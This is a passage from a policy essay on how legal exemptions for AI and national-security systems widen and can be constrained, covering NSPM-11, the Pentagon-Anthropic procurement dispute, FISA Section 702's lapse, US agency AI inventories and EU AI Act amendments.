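EPIC also points out that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional rights and privacy protections also cover non-citizens in the country. The wording should not change anyone's legal rights, since the memorandum requires agencies to follow applicable law. But an analyst who reads "citizens" may take less care with a permanent resident's data.

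Some specialists see a smaller change. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Michael Horowitz, who worked on military technology in Biden's Pentagon, finds "more continuity than change" because both memoranda make human commanders responsible for how the military uses AI. He doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considers NSPM-11 more restrictive than Trump's earlier AI directives. Both judgments are compatible with a large loss of detail, because the second memorandum kept the general responsibility but dropped specific rules.

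### What has followed

NSPM-11 required several documents by 3 September 2026, including a policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. By early December there was no public sign of the policy or the updated directive. The annex may well exist, but outsiders cannot tell.

The missing policy matters most, because it could restore much of what the framework required. Under NSPM-11, the policy should match the civilian rules as closely as is "appropriate", and the Committee on National Security Systems has to write it with the budget office. A week after NSPM-11, Trump rebuilt that committee in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). Its four members represent the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence, the National Security Agency and the budget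 office, so three of them come from organisations that the policy would restrict.

NSPM-12 contains some safeguards. Each agency must keep a yearly inventory of its national security systems, including how many of its systems have that status and how many do not. A sudden rise in the number of national security systems would be a good warning that an agency was reclassifying ordinary software, but the inventories go to the National Security Agency, not the public. Agencies must also report incidents that affect these systems. But these are cybersecurity rules, so wrongly labelling someone a terrorist would probably not count as an incident if the system was working as designed.

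The rules for autonomous weapons are in a better state. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". When NSPM-11 ordered the update, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon about the risks of rushing it and asked what would protect soldiers and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' control (Gallego 2026).

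The update to the weapons directive is late, but the old directive still applies until it is replaced, because NSPM-11 did not rescind it. For other AI in national security systems, the White House cancelled the existing rules at once and gave officials 90 days to write new ones. If it had kept the framework in force until the new policy took effect, a missed deadline would not have left a gap in the rules.

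Under the framework, one set of rules or the other was supposed to govern every use. By that standard, the exemption for national security systems has widened because it lost its safeguards. The loss could be temporary. It also broke no promise to Congress, since one president made the bargain and another ended it.

### Limits set by suppliers

While the framework was still in force, a different kind of substitute rule, set by contract, came under attack. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", even if the government's own rules allowed these uses.

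Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

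Anthropic sued, but on 25 September a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

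NSPM-11 turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. Security agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system their staff depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This extends to subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

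The text concerns a company's *capability* to prevent use, which is narrower than the ban on usage limits that commentators generally take it to be. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), for example, describes it as an order to end contracts with companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. A remote off-switch clearly gives a company that capability, but a sentence in a contract does so only if the company can enforce it. A model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests is somewhere in between. Companies that want to keep some limits therefore have room to argue, though the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic will discourage most of them from trying.

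The government has a good argument against letting suppliers set the rules. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a soldier should not learn during a battle that a supplier objects to the operation. A supplier can also loosen its limits whenever it wants more business, and Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national-security customers before the dispute.

Suppliers' limits are also hard to enforce and easy to avoid. A company may not see what a customer does on a classified network, and it loses sales if it objects. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the dispute was also partly about wording, because what Anthropic's chief executive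 meant by "fully autonomous weapons" differed from the Pentagon's own term.

Still, "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law behind it. If an AI law exempts national security systems and the president has cancelled the substitute rules, many uses become lawful by default. For example, the framework banned guessing people's ethnicity from their faces, but no general federal AI law forbids it. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, says the unanswered question is whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. He thinks it should be Congress. If so, suppliers' terms are best treated as a stopgap until legislators act.

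### Statute or memorandum

A memorandum is quick to write and easy to revise, which suits a technology that changes every few months, but one signature was enough to cancel the framework. Both the framework and NSPM-11 also state that they create no rights enforceable in court, so a person whom an AI system wrongly labelled a threat could not have relied on either.

Agencies may also take a memorandum less seriously. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of how Pentagon projects follow six principles for responsible AI that the department set out in a 2021 memo. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of ten projects said their requirements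 did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system once it was in use. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

The review shows that rules can stay in force after the staff who make them work are gone. But it covered only ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. It also doesn't show that a statute would have done better, because Congress can underfund a statutory office too.

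Statutory safeguards survived June 2026 intact because NSPM-11 could not cancel them. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) explains that Congress used its defence bill for 2025 to require yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* added a duty to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. According to the legal research group LawAI, the 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses.

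Congress may go further. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a defence bill for 2027 with rules on autonomous weapons and military AI that emphasise human judgment (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The rules largely follow a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which would also require the Pentagon to monitor autonomous weapons consistently after deploying them (U.S. Senate, 2026).

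Horowitz and Kahn object that the Senate's draft contains dozens of pages of detailed rules based on a poor understanding of how much autonomy weapons already have. Since the 1980s, for example, the Patriot missile system has been able to detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. Their objection is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute. Legislators can instead enact a few minimum standards and leave the rest to the executive, which could revise its own rules but not remove the minimum standards.

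### Published or classified

The framework was public, as were the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses that departments had to keep, except for classified annexes. NSPM-11 is also public, but its annex is classified and its testing methods will be published only "where appropriate".

Most prohibitions can be published safely. An enemy learns nothing useful from a rule that American agencies may not infer religion from a face scan, but could exploit the error rate of a targeting system. A drafter can therefore require the government to publish the rules while letting it keep the results of applying them secret. Where a rule would itself reveal a secret capability, the government could send it to the legislature's intelligence committee and publish only the date it took effect or changed. If nothing were published, the people who agreed to the exemption could not tell whether its substitute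 rules still existed.

### Tying the exemption to its substitute

The simplest protection is to make the exemption depend on the substitute rules. The amended EU AI Act uses a similar idea for products, since the Commission may limit a duty only where the other safety law protects people at least as well. For national security systems, a single sentence could do it:

> This Act does not apply to an AI system used as part of a national security system while published rules in force require that use to meet the standards in Schedule 2. If those rules end or fall below those standards, this Act applies to the system from the 90th day afterwards.

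Schedule 2 would contain the minimum standards: a list of prohibited uses, a realistic test before any use that could cause someone to lose their life, liberty or job, and a review by a qualified officer outside the unit that runs the system.

If this clause had been in a statute in June 2026, the 90 days would have run out on 3 September, the same day the new governance policy was due. A published policy that met the standards would have kept the exemption in force. Without one, the main law would have applied to the exempt systems. The agencies that wanted the exemption would therefore have had the strongest reason to finish the policy on time, whereas under the actual arrangement they lose nothing by being late.

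The clause works well only if it is in a statute. The exclusion of national security systems is in a budget office memorandum, so a president could have deleted a clause there as easily as he cancelled the framework. The clause would still have been worth including, because he would have had to delete it openly.

Governments would try to satisfy the clause with empty rules. An agency might replace twelve practices with a sentence telling commanders to act responsibly and argue that its rules still meet the standards. Schedule 2 therefore needs standards that someone can check, such as "test the system in realistic conditions before using it" rather than "ensure rigorous assurance". The statute should also name someone outside the security agencies, with clearance to read classified rules, to decide whether the rules have fallen below the standards. To deal with the problem the auditors found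 at the Pentagon, Schedule 2 could require that the reviewing officer's post be filled, so that a long vacancy would end the exemption, as a repeal would.

The military's best objection is that the clause could suddenly apply civilian duties to a system in the middle of a war. Ninety days reduces that risk but leaves a period with no rules. A better clause would keep the old rules binding on agencies until the new ones or the main law take over, as Directive 3000.09 has done in practice since September. In the United States, there may also be a constitutional dispute over how far Congress can regulate a president's conduct of military operations. Standards for testing a system before an agency uses it are probably easier to defend than rules about particular strikes, so a cautious drafter would put the tests in Schedule 2 first.

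## Setting end dates, waivers and reporting duties

An exemption tied to its substitute rules ends if a government cancels those rules. But while the rules stay in force, the exemption can outlast the reason for it by decades, so the drafter also has to decide when the exemption ends and who can extend it.

The EU AI Act's security exemption lasts until the EU votes to repeal it. A waiver under the White House budget office's AI rules lasts as long as an official recertifies it each year. An exemption with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so its supporters, rather than its opponents, have to win a vote.

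*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes a debate in the first US Congress over whether a tax on imports should have an end date. Some members thought it unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that without one, the president or a single house could block the repeal, and Congress added an end date.

### How long an exemption survives

Suppose a legislature exempts AI used in border security. If the exemption has the same chance of surviving each year, its chance of surviving ten years is that yearly chance raised to the tenth power.

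| Design | Chance of continuing each year | Chance of surviving 10 years | Chance of surviving 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts until repealed | 0.99 | 90% | 78% |
| Officials renew it yearly | 0.98 | 82% | 60% |
| Legislature votes yearly | 0.90 | 35% | 7% |

An exemption with a 90 percent chance of renewal at each decision has about a one in three chance of surviving ten decisions. The time between decisions matters as much as who makes them. If the legislature votes only every five years, the exemption has an 81 percent chance of surviving the two votes held in a decade, almost the same as with yearly renewal by officials.

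Real renewals are not independent of each other, although the calculation treats them as if they were. One reason is that some exemptions have more support than others. Suppose half have enough support to pass every vote, while the other half pass each vote 80 percent of the time. The average chance of renewal at the first vote is still 90 percent, but 55 percent of the exemptions survive ten votes instead of 35 percent. An exemption that has survived five votes has about a 95 percent chance of surviving the sixth, because it probably belongs to the well-supported half.

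A renewal can also make the next one easier. Companies build products that depend on the exemption, and legislators who voted for it twice would have to explain a change of mind. Presidents have renewed the September 11 emergency 25 times in a row, which suggests that renewal became routine.

### Evidence on sunset clauses

Gersen found that Congress renews some temporary laws and lets others expire, and that neither outcome is routine. It renewed a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. It let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992, and a ban on certain assault weapons in 2004. These examples don't show how often each outcome occurs, since nobody had systematically compared temporary and permanent laws when Gersen wrote.

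Gersen's main argument for end dates is that a second vote lets legislators use what they have learned since the first. This is most useful when they know little at the start, as with a newly recognised risk. Legislators deciding today what to exempt from an AI law are in a similar position.

However, legislators may examine a temporary law less carefully because they expect another chance to review it. People also behave differently when they know a benefit will end. A company with a three-year research exemption might run ten years' worth of risky experiments before it expires, so the legislature would learn little about how companies would use a permanent one. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

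From 1976, about half the American states passed laws that set end dates for agencies or regulations, which would expire unless they survived a periodic review. According to Gersen, the idea soon fell out of favour because the reviews took a lot of work and had few clear benefits. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes how legislatures can also use these laws to bargain with the executive over what agencies do. A drafter who wants legislators to take a review seriously should probably save end dates for the few exemptions that could do real harm.

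Sponsors sometimes hope that an end date, or sunset clause, will win over a law's opponents, but sunset clauses did not raise support overall in an experiment on 1,639 American adults (Underhill and Ayres, 2022, *Sunsets Are for Suckers*). Each participant read about a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. The researchers randomly varied whether the law had a sunset clause and whether it leaned liberal, conservative or neither. The clauses made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones.

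The participants were members of the public, and legislators bargaining over a real bill may behave differently. The result still gives sponsors reason to be cautious about accepting a broad exemption just because it is temporary, since the end date may make the exemption easier to accept without making it more likely to end.

The length of a law's term also affects when people lobby. Gersen expects them to treat a ten-year law as permanent in its early years and lobby accordingly, whereas opponents of a three-year law can save their effort for the deadline.

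### Section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires the US government to get a court order for each person it wants to watch. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2008, Congress added Section 702, which has an end date and in effect exempts surveillance of foreigners abroad from that duty. A special court approves general procedures for up to a year, and the government can then order communications companies to hand over the messages of anyone who fits them. The government also collects messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can search these without a warrant.

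Congress renewed Section 702 for five or six years at a time in 2012 and 2018, but for only two years in April 2024. The 2024 law banned most FBI searches made solely to find evidence of a crime. A proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

The same law also widened the power. It let the government give orders to many more kinds of business, including some that merely have access to equipment carrying other people's communications. It added international drug trafficking to the subjects of surveillance and allowed searches to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States.

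The two-year term expired on 20 April 2026. By then the House had rejected both an 18-month extension without changes and a five-year extension with some changes, according to *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026). Congress instead passed a ten-day extension, which Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*, credits to members of both parties who were holding out for a warrant rule. A further extension ran to 12 June.

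A three-year deal to renew Section 702 with moderate reforms seemed possible until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official known for attacking Trump's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that even the Democrats closest to the intelligence agencies then refused to renew the law. Trump made a deal harder by linking it to an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, 198 to 218, and Section 702 expired the next night for the first time since 2008.

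Someone who had watched the earlier renewals might have put the chance of another at well over 90%. That renewal failed largely because of an appointment unrelated to how well the programme worked. A sunset clause guarantees a decision, but legislators may base it on something other than the merits.

### What happened after the deadline

The surveillance continued after Section 702 expired because the 2008 law lets existing court approvals run to their own end dates. The court had approved the programme for another year on 17 March, so the government can keep using Section 702 until March 2027, nine months after it expired. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) that no court had tested this. But Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's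 Repeal* (2026) explains that the surveillance court enforced a similar clause in 2008, after an earlier law had expired and a company had refused to comply. The Brennan Center (2026) identifies the company as Yahoo.

Specialists disagree about how dangerous the lapse was. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said it was clearly not a "horrific risk" but that Congress was irresponsible to accept any risk it could avoid. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center thought the risk was limited because companies that refuse to comply face fines of $250,000 a day.

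A wind-down period is sensible, because an investigation of a bomb plot shouldn't have to stop the moment a deadline passes. But a long one removes much of the pressure the deadline was meant to create. If the court's approval had also been due to end in June, both sides would have had more reason to settle.

The expiry also repealed the neighbouring sections, including the rule that the government needs a court order to target an American abroad, so an end date meant for a power also removed a safeguard. Shortly before the lapse, two Senate committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. An end date set by the legislature is a much weaker limit if the president can replace the expired power by executive order.

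By 20 November Congress had not renewed Section 702. The Democrats had won the midterm elections, and the new Congress was likely to demand more protection for Americans' privacy. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to renew it before the new members arrived by attaching the renewal to the yearly defence bill. Himes wanted to act quickly because he expected "a very different 702" otherwise. Privacy advocates quoted in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) accused Himes and Senator Mark Warner of ignoring the voters.

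### Deadlines can also add powers

The 2024 renewal illustrates a serious objection to sunset clauses, which is that they give an agency a regular opportunity to seek new powers that it would not have under a permanent exemption. The agency can ask for those powers in the renewal bill, which many legislators feel they have to pass before the deadline. Members who dislike the additions may vote for them anyway, because they do not want the blame if the old power lapses and an attack follows.

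The same deadline produced the limits on FBI searches, though, and in 2026 it gave opponents enough leverage to block a renewal that lacked reforms. A deadline probably helps the side that is less afraid of a lapse. When an exemption for company research is about to expire, critics can demand a narrower text because the companies fear the lapse and the public mostly doesn't. Many voters would also fear the lapse of a security exemption, which gives the agency more bargaining power.

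A legislature can reduce the problem by guaranteeing a vote on a plain extension and requiring a separate bill for anything that widens the exemption. Legislators can then renew the existing exemption without widening it.

The following clause combines these points.

1. This exemption ends on 30 June 2029. The legislature may extend it for up to four years at a time.
2. A bill that extends this exemption may narrow it but may not widen it.
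3. The regulator must publish a report on the use of this exemption at least six months before it ends.
4. Anyone who lawfully relied on this exemption on its last day may continue the same use for 90 days.
5. The end of this exemption does not end any rule that protects people from exempt systems.

The date in paragraph 1 should fall in the first year of a new legislature, so that newly elected members make the decision and nobody can rush it through before they arrive. Paragraph 4 gives users three months instead of the nine that Section 702 allowed. Some military systems might need longer, and the drafter could name them in advance.

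Paragraphs 1 and 2 would be ordinary law, so a later legislature could usually override them. But a majority that wanted to widen the exemption would have to set aside a written rule in public.

### Extensions for nine uses in ten

The US budget office's March 2024 memorandum gave federal agencies until 1 December to adopt the minimum practices for AI affecting rights or safety, or stop using it. Agencies had 227 such uses that year, and 206 of them, about 91 percent, received extensions of up to a year.

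Some of these extensions had good reasons. Eight months is a short time to test a medical system properly, and switching it off could harm patients. But when nine in ten uses get more time, the original deadline affects hardly anyone. Either the deadline was unrealistic or agencies had learned they could miss it, and the total does not show which.

In April 2025, before the extensions had run out, the Office of Management and Budget replaced the memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which gave agencies another 365 days. A system that should have met the standards in December 2024 now had until 3 April 2026, 16 months longer, and no official had to decide that this system needed the time.

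The new memorandum also changed which systems it covers. Its duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies class 445 of the 3,611 uses in the latest inventory, or about 12 percent, as high-impact. The rise from 227 to 445 may reflect more AI, better reporting or the new definition, so it is not a measure of growing risk.

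The 206 uses are also hard to trace individually. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lets agencies delete the column of identification numbers from the inventories they publish. If a system is missing from the new list, an outsider often cannot tell whether the agency retired it, renamed it or merged it with another.

### Missing answers and broken rules

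FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the April 2026 deadline for AI risk management (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The table sorts their answers by how much each one proves.

| What the agency published | Examples | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Completed answers | Labor; Veterans Affairs, for 90 high-impact uses | The agency reports that it complied |
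| Unfinished steps | NASA's independent review; one system at the Environmental Protection Agency | Probably a breach, unless the agency had a waiver |
| No information on appeals | State Department | Unclear, since the duty applies only "when appropriate" |
| A new classification | Two systems at the Energy Department | The duties no longer apply, rightly or wrongly |
| No updated inventory | Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Nothing about whether the systems comply |

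Only the second row shows something close to proven non-compliance. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the system's independent review as incomplete. The memorandum requires agencies to safely stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices.

A blank answer may not be a breach. Agencies have to complete the risk questions only for high-impact systems in full use, so they can leave them blank for pilot projects. They also had to publish their inventories in January, more than two months before the deadline, so a blank at that time was not evidence of a breach.

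Other blanks matter a great deal. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and look for a match in a database. The department had neither updated its inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions. A partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the app follows the rules.

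The reclassification row is the most interesting for a drafter. The Energy Department changed two Microsoft Copilot products from high-impact to not high-impact, which freed them from the duties. This may well have been correct, since the output of an assistant that summarises emails is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses back to development or retired them. If staff stopped using them, the rule worked as intended.

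FedScoop found only one waiver in use, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory. It excused a document search tool from independent review, although the tool wasn't high-impact. Waivers may be rare because agencies were complying, or because a waiver is the hardest way to avoid the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer has to justify each one in writing, report it to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Changing a system's classification can take much less work, because the memorandum requires a written explanation only for uses on its list of those presumed to be high-impact.

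A drafter should therefore require the same record for a reclassification as for a waiver. The law should also limit the number of yearly renewals, which the American memorandum does not do. It could let the official who granted a waiver renew it twice and require someone outside the agency to approve any further renewals. Each extension should specify the unfinished step and its deadline, so that an agency still testing for accuracy cannot use that as a reason to delay staff training.

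### What a report should record

The trouble with the American inventories suggests what a report on an exemption should contain. For each exempt system, waiver or extension, it should record:

- an identification number that stays the same if the system gets a new name or classification;
- the provision relied on and the duties it lifts;
- the official who decided, the reason, and the start and end dates;
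- the rules that apply instead, and the latest test under them;
- every body that uses the system or receives its results;
- any change since the last report.

Each question about compliance needs a fixed set of answers, such as "done", "not done", "not yet due", "waived" and "withheld", so that an agency cannot leave a blank that might mean any of them. The regulator should treat a missing report as a breach in itself, so that it can act against the agency without first proving that the system is unsafe.

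These records take time to keep, and requiring a long form for every spelling checker would discredit the whole system. The budget office sensibly lets agencies report 20 common uses together, including scheduling meetings and drafting documents, but requires a separate entry if one of them becomes high-impact.

### Classified reports and public counts

The full report on a secret system should stay with the agency that uses it, as should the record of reasons in the redrafted security clause. A summary should go to the legislature's intelligence committee and to a second recipient, such as the national auditor, because committee members who work closely with the intelligence services may come to share their view. Baratta calls Himes, who is in line to chair the House committee, the intelligence community's strongest ally in Congress.

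The reports also have to arrive before the legislature votes on renewal. The chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to declassify and publish the surveillance court's March 2026 order on Section 702 within 15 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government had apparently still not published it by 22 June, ten days after the law expired. The public debate over renewal therefore took place without the court's latest view of the programme.

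Governments can publish much without helping an enemy. American intelligence agencies already publish a yearly estimate of how many people they target under Section 702. The estimate is in the hundreds of thousands, and no target can tell from it whether he is one of them. Similarly, under the budget office's guidance, an agency that withholds systems from its public inventory must still publish how many of them have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each. It also may not withhold an entry to hide a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment.

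Under the guidance, however, the Pentagon must report its waivers but does not have to publish an inventory. If it reported 12 systems with waivers, outsiders could not tell whether it had 15 systems in total or 5,000. A public count therefore needs to include the total number of systems as well as the number with waivers.

The main danger in publishing counts comes from small numbers. If a naval intelligence unit's count rises from zero to one a month after a known purchase, a foreign service can guess what the unit bought. The government can avoid this by combining small units, giving ranges instead of exact figures and publishing a year late.

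The figures most useful to the public are often of little use to an enemy. Suppose a government reports that its intelligence services use between 200 and 250 exempt systems, and that the police had access to none of them last year and to 30 this year. Legislators would know to ask what the police are doing with those 30 systems, while a foreign agent would learn almost nothing about how to avoid detection.

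## Noticing that an exemption has widened, and closing it

Reports on an exemption are useful only if someone compares them with what legislators originally agreed to. That reviewer will learn little from the text of the law, because three of the four routes of widening leave it unchanged. Each route can still be detected from other records, if someone has kept the right ones.

| Route | Sign | Record a reviewer needs |
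|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | Someone relies on the exemption for a kind of use that officials used to treat as covered by the law | Dated copies of every legal opinion and guidance note, and the reason given for each use |
| Reclassification | The exempt share rises while the systems keep doing the same jobs | Counts of exempt and non-exempt systems, with identification numbers that survive a change of label |
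| Amendment | A bill changes a date, threshold or definition on which the exemption depends | The law before and after, with the changes marked, and the original statement of purpose |
| Loss of safeguards | A promised report, test or inspection stops, but exempt use continues | A list of the safeguards, who is responsible for each, and when they last carried it out |

These signs are reasons to investigate, but they don't prove that an exemption has widened. Suppose a customs agency has 100 AI systems, of which 10 are exempt. A year later, it still has 100, but 40 are exempt. If 28 of the additional 30 can be matched by identification number to systems that did the same work under the ordinary rules a year earlier, the agency has almost certainly reclassified them. If it bought all 30 that year for the purpose the exemption was written for, it has applied the exemption to more systems without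 widening it.

Reinterpretation is the hardest kind of widening to see from outside, because governments usually keep their lawyers' advice confidential. Amendments are the easiest to see, but their effect may be hard to work out, as with the EU's changes to its AI Act.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in dozens of places. The EU's official journal published it on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect three days later, less than a week before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. The table gives an assessment of the changes that affect exemptions.

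| Change | Judgement |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Timing only for designs first sold after those dates; widening for designs first sold before them |
| Machinery moves to its own regulation | Mostly a change of venue, if the replacement rules arrive |
| Relief for small firms extends to larger ones | Widening, on a modest scale |
| Narrower definition of "safety component" | Mostly clarification |
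| The Commission may limit duties that other safety laws duplicate | No widening so far |
| Shorter register entries for systems that companies class as not high-risk | No widening, but reclassification becomes harder to see |
| Two new bans | The opposite of widening |

The postponement moves duties for listed uses such as hiring and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU had a good reason for the delay, since the technical standards companies need to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies.

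But another article of the Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The omnibus moves the cut-off from 2 August 2026 to the new start dates. According to a recital, a company that has sold even one unit by then can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties.

A company that sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version for years, although under the original dates it would have had to comply from the start. This part of the postponement is permanent, so it widens the exemption for older systems. Software makers update their products often, and many will lose the exemption when they do, but some may put off improvements to keep it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

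Legislators could have postponed the duties without moving the cut-off. Systems first sold during the delay would then have had to comply once the duties began, perhaps with extra time for redesign. A reader who checked only the new start dates would miss that the cut-off had moved too. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with additions in green and deletions in red, which helps, but the reader still has to work out how a change in one article affects another.

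For machinery, the omnibus requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own duties for products begin, so there should be no gap. But if the Commission is late, the omnibus has no clause that brings machinery back under the AI Act's requirements, and only the ordinary machinery rules would apply.

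Most of the requirements to be carried over, such as testing, documentation, quality control and incident reports, apply to manufacturers. They do not include Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires users of a high-risk system to assign competent people to oversee it, and employers to inform workers before using it. A factory with an AI-controlled press may escape those duties unless workplace-safety law imposes similar ones, and to that extent the move also widens the exemption.

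The relief for small firms now extends to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These companies can use simplified documents. Their maximum fine for most violations used to be the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of turnover, and it is now the lower of the two. For a firm with a turnover of €150 million, the maximum has fallen from €15 million to €4.5 million. The firm still has to meet the duties, and the lower maximum does not apply to violations of the bans.

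The new definition of a safety component refers to the component's intended purpose, which the provider determines. A manufacturer might therefore describe a braking aid as a convenience feature. The omnibus limits this by keeping a component in the high-risk class if its failure would endanger health and safety, however the manufacturer describes it.

The change to the register matters more to a reviewer than to the companies. A company can decide that its system for a listed use, such as hiring, poses no significant risk, but it must still enter the system in the register, an EU database. The entry still states which legal condition the company relies on. It no longer has to summarise the company's grounds or list the countries where the system is on sale. National authorities can request the full assessment, but a competitor or journalist who suspects that a company has misclassified its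 product has less information to check.

The omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff in AI, from ensuring a sufficient level of knowledge to taking measures that support it. This change lowers the standard for everyone, so it is not an exemption.

The EU deal was due in late April 2026, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over the list of product laws delayed it. The negotiators moved only machinery and left eleven other product laws, on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices, where they were. They also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the amended Act, both bans apply from 2 December 2026.

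### The defence exemption in EU chemicals law

The second amendment of 2026 openly widened an exemption. Since 2006, the chemicals law REACH has let member states exempt substances where necessary in the interests of defence. The old text allowed this "in specific cases for certain substances". The text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which negotiators agreed on 19 May, keeps the defence condition but allows exemptions "for substances". The package has since become law, according to The Good Lobby's *The EU Defence Omnibus is now law*.

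Both versions state the same purpose, so a reviewer who compared only the purpose would find no change. But the deleted words had required a government to limit exemptions to particular chemicals in particular cases. Without them, a government could probably make a single decision exempting every coating its arms factories use. If an AI law lets a minister exempt "specific" systems, its drafter should expect someone to propose deleting that word.

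The recitals say the aim is to broaden the exemption, citing the worsened geopolitical situation and suggesting that some governments had not used the flexibility they already had. The second reason is a weaker argument for new wording, since a government that under-uses an exemption may only need better advice. But a country that has to produce ammunition quickly has a serious reason to want fewer case-by-case decisions.

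Three committees of the European Parliament had wanted stricter conditions. The European Parliament's *Defence readiness and facilitating defence investments and conditions for defence industry* (2025) summarises the position they adopted that December:

- Governments would grant an exemption only where it was demonstrably necessary and proportionate, and essential for maintaining defence capability.
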